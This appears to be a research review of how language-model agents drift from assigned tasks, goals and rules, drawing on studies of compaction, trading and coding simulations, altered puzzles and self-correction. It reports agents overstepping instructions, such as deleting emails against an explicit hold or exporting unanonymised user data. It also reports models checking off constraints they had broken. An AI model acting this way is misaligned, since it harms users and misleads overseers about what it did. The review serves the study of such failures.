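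In one of these cases, a user asking about plants briefly mentioned a one-gallon fish tank set up for a friend's child. Later conversations covered a 5-gallon tank and, at length, a 20-gallon one. The user then asked how many tanks they had, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", and the model answered two. Fan and colleagues think that the much-discussed tank crowded out the one mentioned briefly. Competition for attention would produce this sort of error. But with the same history and its reasoning mode off, the same model gave the correct answer, three. Over 50 questions of this type, accuracy was 84 percent with reasoning off and 76 percent with it on, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

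On MemoryArena, which tests agents on linked tasks over several sessions, state drift accounted for 63.5 percent of failures in shopping, 38.5 percent in search and 19.0 percent in travel planning, where misunderstanding the request was more common. These figures are probably too high. Two people labelled 12 failures, chosen to include many on which the judges had disagreed. One found drift in 8 percent and the other in 25 percent, while the judges had found it in 50 percent. The judges also hardly agreed on why the model had used the wrong fact, so the rates are not direct evidence about attention.

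Fan and colleagues then tested whether an explicit record of the current facts helps. Their system, StateMem, has a model turn each message into short entries and link each entry to the ones it depends on. When a fact changes, the system marks the old entry as replaced and flags the entries that depended on it. The model answers from the entries that are still current. On 322 questions about revised facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 14.9 percent right with the whole conversation in its context, 20.5 percent with the best existing method and 36.3 percent with StateMem. Marking replaced facts brought the largest single gain.

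A simpler version prompts the model to list the successive values of each relevant fact before it answers. Adding this step to six existing memory and search systems raised accuracy on these questions by 32 to 67 points, and it beat a control prompt of similar length and cost by 15 to 32 points. These are best-case figures, because the researchers built the questions around the same errors that their method prevents. On LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy with the listing step ranged from 5 points below the control to 5 points above it.

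The main difficulty here seems to be working out which of several stated values applies now, not the length of the conversation. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 13.2 percent right on conversations of about 3,000 tokens and 17.4 percent on those of 7,000 to 15,000. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of questions, but 3,000 tokens is very short for a current model.

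### Constraints that the model can repeat

In Kruthof's experiment, models could restate the constraints that their proposals broke. If a request lost its hold because the model forgot it, the model should be unable to do this. An earlier version of the study was titled *Models Recall What They Violate*. The study's benchmark, DriftBench, includes 38 research briefs and 2,146 runs, or 2,116 without leftover pilot runs.

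This rate varied widely between models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, Llama-3.3-70B restated the constraints correctly but still stretched or broke one in 93.4 percent of its runs under pressure, compared with 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the highest rate was 98.7 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Dilution by a growing context is an unlikely cause, because the longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the model's context window. Most of the departures from constraints also appeared early, when very little text had built up. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from a constraint in 42 percent of runs on the first turn, before any pressure. The share rose to 79 percent on the second turn, with the first request for changes, and to only 87 percent by the fifth.

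The models' own checklists are even harder to reconcile with forgetting. The prompts asked each model to end by checking its proposal against the constraints. In runs by the five commercial models, a judge found 282 cases in which a proposal departed from a constraint. The model listed that constraint in its checklist in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223 and never reported a problem.

A constraint that the model can repeat when asked could still have too little influence on the proposal as the model writes it. A direct question about the constraint requires the model to address it, whereas a request for more novelty does not. Kruthof points out that the restatements do not measure how much a constraint influences the writing.

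This weaker form of the view may still be right, but the contexts were short, so something other than their length would have to explain the loss of influence. The user's latest request is the obvious candidate, although GPT-5.4 received the same requests and its adherence hardly changed. Asking models to restate the brief partway through, which put it back in recent text, helped some models and left others almost unchanged.

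### Constraints lost in a summary

Compaction can remove a request from the context entirely, and it can happen before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that agents have a reason to compact early because their performance falls on long contexts.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models break a rule given to them at the start of a long session. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. The study used nine rules and seven models from different families. It covers 1,323 episodes, but each model has only 27 in each of the seven conditions. The table shows how often the models broke the rule in three of the conditions.

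| Model | Rule in full context | After one compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

The models never broke the rule when a summary kept it, but broke it in 38 percent of cases when a summary dropped it. Both figures include some summaries that a simulated attacker had tried to influence.

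Tests on GLM-5.1 separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long context. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke the rules in 53 percent of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its good score in the table comes from how it summarises. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also reports no violations when a summary kept the constraints and a violation rate of 87 percent when it omitted them.

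How often this happens in practice depends on the compaction and the type of rule. Chen set a tight word limit on summaries, and lowering it from 300 words to 15 cut the share that kept the rule from 88 to 23 percent. Rules were unaffected when they were in a system message that the software preserved. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 for safety norms such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow without being told.

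*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a more natural test. An agent running gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Compaction happened once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions, so a very long context alone did not make it ignore the instruction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the next user message restated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A summary may therefore do harm in other ways too, perhaps by presenting the deletions as the next task.

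Good summaries can keep an agent on its task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a search that twelve models each summarized. All twelve summaries kept a list of prize winners and mentioned that one clue was still unresolved. Every run that continued from one of these summaries succeeded, in two to five actions, whereas the original run had needed eleven.

These experiments mostly test whether a rule survives, and the rule is only part of the task. In Chen's sessions, the user explicitly asks for the forbidden action, so an agent that complies has lost the rule but has not set itself a new goal. None of the experiments shows a summary turning a repair task into an optimisation task, although the loss of the rule suggests how that could happen.

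Compaction also cannot explain violations that come before it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined agents under three rules, including a ban on internet use, and recorded whether each violation came before or after the first compaction. For at least one model, the timing ruled out compaction as the cause. In the runs without an earlier violation, all 26 violations after a compaction involved internet use. Agents broke the other two rules only before the first compaction, when no summary could yet have removed those rules.

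## The view that the model is pulled toward another task

The omission of the user's request from a summary explains why a model stops working on it, but not what the model does instead. The cache agent could have abandoned the repair to write documentation or rename variables, but it worked on speed. On the view that models are pulled, something attracts the model to the new task. It could be a problem the model saw often in training, a goal its training favoured, or something in its environment that pushes it that way. The cache agent had a benchmark number it could raise with every change, but nothing to measure for the race condition.

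Unlike the other views, this one predicts which task a model will drift to. Runs that leave the same task should mostly end up on the same other task. Removing the pull toward that other task should keep the model on its original task, even in a long run. Given two goals, a model should also switch more readily to the one its training favours than away from it.

### The familiar version of an altered puzzle

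The clearest cases are puzzles that look like a famous one but differ in a single condition. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, with each number after the first two being the sum of the two before it. Jang, Kim and colleagues changed the puzzle in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) so that the pair is "permanently infertile". No rabbits are born, so the answer is one pair however many months pass.

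A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model went wrong in roughly these steps:

1. It notes that the rabbits are permanently infertile.
2. It remarks that, read literally, this makes the problem trivial.
3. It decides that the condition must mean "temporarily infertile", as newborn rabbits are.
4. It applies Fibonacci's rule.

The model changes the premise at step 3. Even a flawless step 4 can then give 8 pairs in the sixth month instead of 1, so the model has drifted by the test of a perfect final output. It had not forgotten the condition, because it discussed the condition just before replacing it. In another case, the puzzle's instructions included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

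Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity. They built a test set of 80 altered puzzles, based on ten originals, and 84 altered problems from mathematics benchmarks, and compared models with and without long reasoning. To exclude responses that misread the problem, they had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered conditions, and calculated accuracy only on the responses that passed. The table shows this accuracy on the puzzles.

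| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 66% | 52% |

In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B recognized the changed conditions in 96 percent of its responses, so misreading explains very little of its low score. The gap also varies widely between models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows almost none.

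The mathematics problems are weaker evidence because some of the answer keys are wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of these problems as samples. In one, the task is to find every x other than 1 that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key counts x = −1 as a solution, although it makes the denominator zero. In another, the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using each integer from 1 to 9 once, with a to f consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) equals 1/84. In a third, the task is to find the least value of a sum, but none exists because one term can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. A model that treats such a problem as possibly mistaken is right to do so, and the wrong keys lower the score of whichever mode finds the correct answer more often.

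Distrusting an odd condition can be sensible in ordinary use, since people do make typing errors. Jang and colleagues list this distrust as one of three patterns in the failed reasoning. In the other two, the model tries one interpretation after another instead of accepting the plain one, or it attends to only part of the instructions. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors raised its score on the altered problems from AIME, the American math competition, but only from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent, depending on the wording.

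To follow the pull through a response, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. If rⁱ is the i-th of p paragraphs, written as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the contamination ratio is

S = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[cos(rⁱ, r_orig) > cos(rⁱ, r_mod)]

The ratio is the share of paragraphs that resemble the original solution more than the altered one. Accuracy was about the same for ratios up to 40 percent and fell sharply above that. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. This fits a pull toward the familiar original solution, but the measure compares each paragraph with only two solutions, so a paragraph about something else still counts toward whichever is closer.

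Longer reasoning does not always strengthen the pull. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high improved its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 39 to 53 percent. But cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 33 to 54 percent, while lowering it on the originals from 75 to 31 percent. Jang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the cause, because most of the models they tested that other developers had trained this way did worse than the models those developers started from. They did not identify which part of the training is responsible.

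### Longer reasoning with something to be drawn to

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They either asked models for a given amount of reasoning or drew five responses to each question without setting a length, then ranked those by length. With long reasoning, models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests but became less accurate on tasks that contained something misleading.

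One group of questions imitated famous paradoxes. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Gema and colleagues described a room of n people with a 50.7 percent chance of a shared birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1. The models' responses often began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox, then applied its mathematics. Even a correct solution to the paradox would not answer the question about rooms, so this is drift to a different problem.

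Gema and colleagues then added up to seven irrelevant mathematical statements to the same questions. When they set the amount of reasoning, accuracy tended to rise with the number of statements, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. They attribute this to the extra text making the paradox harder to recognise. If irrelevant text did harm by distracting the models from the question, more of it should have lowered accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for a pull, because the researchers weakened the pull without changing the question, and the models then answered the question correctly more often.

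Irrelevant text did lower accuracy on questions that were not modeled on a famous problem. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, inserted probability statements or pieces of Python code, and asked how many fruits they had. As its reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with the probability statements and to about 80 percent with the code. With five probability statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70 percent on its shortest responses and 30 percent on its longest. The models often considered the simple answer partway through and then went back to the distractions. o3's accuracy was more stable.

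In the last task, which concerns a change of premise, the model had to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Hours of study predict grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned only a little, its predictions followed hours of study most closely. As it reasoned longer, they followed sleep and stress more and became less accurate. Giving the model examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

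The grades result is weaker evidence of drift than the paradox questions, because a model that gives sleep too much weight is still doing its original task of predicting grades. The effect was also inconsistent. With a set amount of reasoning and no examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like Opus 4, got worse as its reasoning got longer, while Qwen3-32B got better and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 showed no clear trend. When the models chose their own reasoning length, most trends were flat or unclear.

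### A competing goal in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues tested whether models are drawn to a rival goal, rather than to a known problem as in the puzzles. Later studies of goal drift build on their experiment, which used four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model played a portfolio manager at an invented firm, Apex Capital, and bought and sold stocks once per simulated quarter. The system prompt set a goal, which was to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every stock served one goal or the other, so the model's purchases showed which goal it was following.

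The experiment had four settings:

1. In the baseline, the agent pursues its goal undisturbed.
2. Under pressure, it also receives emails and news that favour the other goal, distracting technical questions, and, once it has begun to give way, news that praises its new course. This lasts 30 quarters.
3. In goal switching, it first pursues the other goal as a means to its own, for up to 64 quarters, and then has ten quarters in which it should return.
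4. The last setting applies the pressure during those ten quarters.

Arike and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds, which determined the messages an agent received. Their goal drift score measures drift through action, based on how far the share of the budget invested in line with the goal fell below the baseline. For goal switching, they added a score for drift through inaction, which measures how much of the final portfolio was in stocks that the agent should have sold. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers count a rise in the share as zero when they average over seeds, so chance variation alone would give an average slightly above zero. This hardly affects the large scores below, but it makes a very small score hard to interpret.

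Under pressure, with a system prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. All four models drifted in both directions, which shows that the surroundings can pull a model toward either goal. They drifted much further toward low emissions than toward profit. A preference acquired in training would produce that difference, but Arike and colleagues point out that the messages, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, may have been more persuasive in one direction than the other.

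While designing the messages, the researchers noticed that appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest worked better than blunt demands. In one effective email, the sender argued that higher profits would help pension funds. Developers train assistants to have these qualities, so this informal observation also suggests that training contributes to the pull.

Drift fell greatly when a firmer system prompt told the agent that it had "one and only" one goal and should completely ignore the other. The reduction was statistically significant for every model and both goals, and largest for the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The pull from emails and news was therefore weak enough that two sentences overcame most of it.

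The same firm prompt was not enough to prevent drift in goal switching, which Arike and colleagues tested only with low emissions as the lasting goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, and it drifted more the longer that phase lasted. When asked for its goal at the end of runs with both switching and pressure, it usually named one that differed from the original, which was consistent with its trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it showed only slight drift through inaction after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the test on newer models, most of which hold their goal well.

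### What pulled the trading agents

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift after goal switching by changing what the agent had in its context.

To test whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift, the researchers replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply and hardly increased with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. The results of this direct test are mostly evidence against the view that a goal loses influence as text accumulates.

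Arike and colleagues tested whether agents were copying their own earlier behaviour by keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too. They take this as a sign of pattern-matching, in which the agent continues whatever it appears to have been doing, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also makes no trades, so it gets a high drift score even though it isn't pursuing profit.

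Finally, they swapped the histories of the strongest and weakest models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift through action when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Large differences between the models remained, and most of the changes were again not significant.

If pattern-matching is the cause, the agent drifts toward whatever it has already been doing. An agent that has bought oil stocks for 30 quarters would be drawn to buy more, and one that had bought wind farms would be drawn to those. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with wrong totals, except that the agent's earlier purchases were correct when it made them, so drift can start without an error.

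### Drift that depends on the value at stake

In the trading simulation, the two goals led to different amounts of drift, but only one pair of goals was involved. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested three pairs of values on coding agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In each run, the agent had to add 12 features to a small project, in random order, while following a rule in its system prompt:

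| Values | Rule on one side | Rule on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Export user records in full | Export them only in anonymous form |
| Convenience and security | Write the test passwords into the code | Never write them into the code |
| Efficiency and security | Reuse an earlier login check | Check again before sensitive operations |

In half of the conditions, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning from the legal department. Saebo and colleagues ran every combination ten times. A program searched the resulting code for signs that the agent had broken the rule.

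Agents broke a rule far more often when it opposed privacy or security than when it protected them. GPT-5 mini almost always followed the rule to export full records when there were no comments opposing it, but almost always broke it when there were. When the model was told to favour efficiency and saw comments in favour of security, its violation rate rose from zero at the first step to 100 percent by the ninth. With the rules reversed, it hardly drifted. Haiku 4.5 also gave up full records for the sake of privacy, and convenience for the sake of security, but it rarely broke the efficiency rule.

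Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, as its clearest violations went from privacy toward utility. It wrote in its messages to the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that its developer may have given it less safety training. That would fit the view well, because models with different training would be pulled in different directions, but nobody outside the company can tell from these results how much safety training the model had.

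The comments complicate the comparison because some give orders, such as a notice banning the export of full records with immediate effect, while Arike and colleagues avoided direct instructions in their messages. An agent that obeys such a notice may believe that someone with authority has changed the task, which makes the case closer to a hijack than to drift. The number of comments also increased during the run, so the rise in violations could come from the amount of pressure rather than the length of the run.

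The program's check may also exaggerate the difference between convenience and security. An agent that overlooks its rule and writes ordinary code without passwords breaks the convenience rule but complies with the security rule. Without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the convenience rule. A language model that checked their work for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases, so some may be oversights. That model did confirm the efficiency result for GPT-5 mini, including the rise to 100 percent.

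### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Those experiments all chose an attraction in advance and checked whether models went toward it. A study led by researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic started from the errors instead. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails at the same task many times fails in the same way each time. They split the average error into two parts:

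Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every attempt gives the same wrong result, and 1 when the average is right and only the scatter causes errors.

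Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers A in 40 percent of its attempts and B in the rest. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and the correct one is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The squared distance from the average is 0.72 for an answer of A and 0.32 for an answer of B, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48. The squared bias and variance add up to 1.2, and variance is 40 percent of their sum. The table compares this model with three others.

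| Share of attempts that are wrong | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 60% | Spread evenly over B, C and D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10% | All B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 10% | Spread evenly over B, C and D | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average but much less consistent. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

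These results challenge the idea of a pull. If the model were drawn more strongly to one wrong answer the longer it reasoned, long attempts should agree with each other more than short ones do. Hägele and colleagues propose instead that small random variations build up along a run unless something corrects them. The model would then drift, but not toward any particular task. Their plain-language summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

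### Why scattered errors can still have a direction

The lower half of the table shows why a high share of variance does not settle whether the model is pulled toward another task. In this form of the calculation, a model with a single favourite wrong answer has an error-incoherence equal to its accuracy, so a pull that acts only occasionally looks like noise. For example, a model that errs in one attempt out of ten, always in favour of B, has an error-incoherence of 0.90, hardly less than the 0.93 of a model with no preference among the wrong answers.

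On programming tasks, the opposite mistake is possible, because the calculation could count drift in many directions as bias. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed. An agent that abandons a repair can fail the same tests whether it goes on to speed up the code or rewrite the documentation, so attempts that drift in different directions can look consistent.

The measure also compares separate runs, whereas drift happens within one. A run that optimises a cache for fifty steps can stay on that one task throughout, even if the next run does something else. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical term "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency"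 as a more exact name. The researcher also noted that they had not studied whether the errors within a single run resemble each other.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the link between scatter and length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of the options than a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. This objection matters less for drift, because long chains would still end in more places than short ones, whatever the reason.

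A more serious limit is that the experiments were least likely to reveal the kind of pull that comes from a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, which are how far the model departs from what training rewarded and how far that reward differs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate the errors of very capable models when the reward is badly chosen. For instance, if training rewards measurable improvement, a model may consistently prefer to raise a score, as the cache agent did.

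### A test of direction

Researchers could test whether drift is directed by running one task many times from the same starting point and recording the task on which each drifted run ends. Directed drift would concentrate these runs on one task, while random drift would spread them more evenly. Suppose 40 of 100 runs of the cache repair drift. If 34 of them end in faster code, three in tidier code and three in documentation, the chance that two drifted runs chosen at random end on the same task is about 73 percent. If ten runs end on each of four tasks, the chance is about 23 percent.

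Drift in the same direction would not be enough to show a pull toward another task, because a task may have only one easy way to go wrong. In the trading simulation, an agent that leaves its goal can only buy the other kind of stock or keep its money, so all drift goes the same way by design. The same is true of the coding agents' rules. The evidence in those two studies is the difference in how often agents drift under opposite conditions. If agents drifted at random, they would leave both goals about equally often, provided the pressure was equally strong.

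The test would therefore need a second part in which the researchers change the feature that may be attracting the model. They could replace the benchmark in the cache project with a list of style warnings. If drifted runs then ended in tidier code as reliably as they had ended in faster code, the project's contents would be determining the direction of drift. If they still ended in faster code, the preference would more likely come from training. If drifted runs ended in many different tasks in both versions, the model would not be pulled toward any particular one.

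## The view that capable models correct themselves

How far a run ends up from its task depends on both what led the model off and what it corrects along the way. At step 8, the cache agent could have reread the user's message, seen that customers would still get old prices, and added the lock. According to the view that capable models correct themselves, they make small departures all the time but repair most of them in ways like this, so runs that end on another task are exceptions and become rarer as models improve.

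If capable models correct themselves, drift should level off instead of growing with the length of the run, and the effect of an error planted in the context should fade as the model continues. Newer models should also drift less than older ones on the same test.

### Text that recovers from damage

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of whether errors build up. If exposure bias makes errors accumulate, a model should write worse after its own text than after an equally long stretch of human text, and the gap should widen as the stretch gets longer.

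The researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia and prompted it with 20 words from an article. Then came a prefix of 20 to 60 words, which was either the real continuation or text the model had written itself. The model wrote 20 more words, and the researchers scored how closely these resembled real Wikipedia text. Their measure is a ratio:

EB-M = score after a human prefix / score after the model's own prefix

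A ratio of 1 means the model's own text does no harm. With BLEU, a score based on short word sequences shared with real text, the ratio was 0.998 after 20 words and 1.001 after 60. The ratio rose gradually for only one of the five scores, the one that reflects the variety of the text, from 1.002 to 1.008. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results.

This measure doesn't show whether the new words fit the earlier text, so He and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for the next word with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so they used one model in place of the human author and trained a smaller model on its output. The resulting ratios were between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with length. In human raters' scores from 0 to 5, the gap in quality was 0.02 points after both 20 and 60 words. The gap in consistency with the earlier text was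 0.12 points after 20 words and 0.13 after 60.

He and colleagues then shuffled the words in the human prefixes, which raised the BLEU ratio to 1.06 for 20-word prefixes and 1.10 for 60-word ones. But when they let the model write for a while before scoring its text, the ratio fell back toward 1. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents errors from building up.

In their printed samples, the model recovered its fluency even when it had no subject to return to. After 120 shuffled words from an article on Frank Headlam, an air vice marshal, it returned to clear sentences about the officer who replaced him. It also went on to write grammatical prose after 120 random words, this time about a party official who had died of cancer.

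The experiment by He and colleagues was not designed to detect an agent losing its task while writing flawless prose, since open-ended writing sets no task to leave. They point out that a model choosing each word without regard to the text before it would pass their test. Their passages were also much shorter than an agent's run, and a bad sentence does not remain in a file as a bad code change does. Much larger models have since shown self-conditioning. Whether errors accumulate is unsettled even for plain text, because Arora and colleagues later reported that they do.

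### A level at which drift settles

Dongre and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that drift in conversations stops growing by itself. With D for a model's divergence from their reference model, GPT-4.1, they describe the change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence D, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g is negative whenever D is large, it pushes the divergence back down.

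As a made-up example, suppose drift follows d(t+1) = 0.8·d(t) + 0.1, so that at each turn the model removes a fifth of its existing drift and adds 0.1 of new drift. Starting from zero, drift rises to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, and levels off at 0.5, where the fifth removed equals the 0.1 added. A model that started at 1 would fall to the same level. Without the correction, drift starting from zero would reach 0.5 after five turns and 10 after a hundred.

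In the same example, if one reminder cuts the drift from 0.5 to 0.2, the drift returns to about 0.47 after ten turns. If a reminder at every turn removes only 0.05, the drift settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5 for as long as the reminders continue.

Dongre and colleagues tested the idea on three models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2-7B. In one task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns. The system prompt required every response to have exactly three bullet points, keep a formal academic tone and stay within a word limit, while the user pressed for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In one example in the paper, with a limit of 130 words, the smaller Llama model wrote 170 and 160 words on the second and third turns, then returned to about 125 after a reminder.

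The other task used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. The tested models played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. A judge model also rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale. For some models, divergence grew again later, as it does after a single reminder in the made-up example.

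### What the fitted slopes show

To look for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

They interpret a negative slope b as a sign that large departures shrink, and estimate the settled level as −a/b. In the made-up example, b is −0.2. The table gives their estimates, and the settled levels are close to those they report for the rewriting task.

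| Model | Slope without reminders | Settled level | Slope with reminders | Settled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Pure noise would also produce a negative slope. Suppose the divergence at each turn is drawn independently at random, with an average of 15. After a draw of 18, the next draw is 3 lower on average, and after a draw of 12, it is 3 higher. The slope is −1, even though the model never corrects itself.

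Most of the fitted slopes are near −1, so the divergence at one turn barely predicts the divergence at the next. This is weak evidence for a restoring force and also evidence against accumulation, because the slope would be near zero if divergence carried over from each turn and built up. The estimates are rough, since that task had only eight turns per conversation. The slope of −2.44 contradicts the claim of a stable level, since it implies that each deviation produces a larger one in the opposite direction. The settled level of the larger Llama model rose with reminders instead of falling.

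The choice of GPT-4.1 as the reference also affects these results. GPT-4.1's own row compares the model with itself, which should give a value near zero, and elsewhere the paper reports that value as below 0.05. GPT-4.1 also receives the whole conversation, including what the tested model has already written. If both models follow the request for an anecdote, they both depart from the task and the divergence stays flat. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that another reference could give different estimates.

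Drift can also level off while a model is still far from its task. Without reminders, the judge's scores on τ-bench averaged below 3 out of 5. The cache agent's distance from its task hardly changed between steps 6 and 8, because by then it was working steadily on speed instead.

One measure of drift may level off while others keep growing. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), the earlier version of Kruthof's study, compares its results with the equilibrium model and finds that they only partly fit. Under pressure, the proposals' adherence to the brief stopped falling after the second turn, but their complexity kept increasing.

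### Agents that repair their own errors

Studies of agents provide more direct evidence of self-correction. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them (52 percent) without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

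Repairs often took only a few steps. In 172 cases, the agent fixed the error without any visible sign of having recognised it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product.

Three models attempted the same set of desktop tasks. The model that made the most errors, 588 in 304 runs, also repaired the smallest share of them, 46 percent. The other two repaired 66 percent of 343 errors in 339 runs and 61 percent of 271 errors in 343 runs. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only 18.7 percent of its faulty steps in tool-use tasks. The two studies define and judge errors differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

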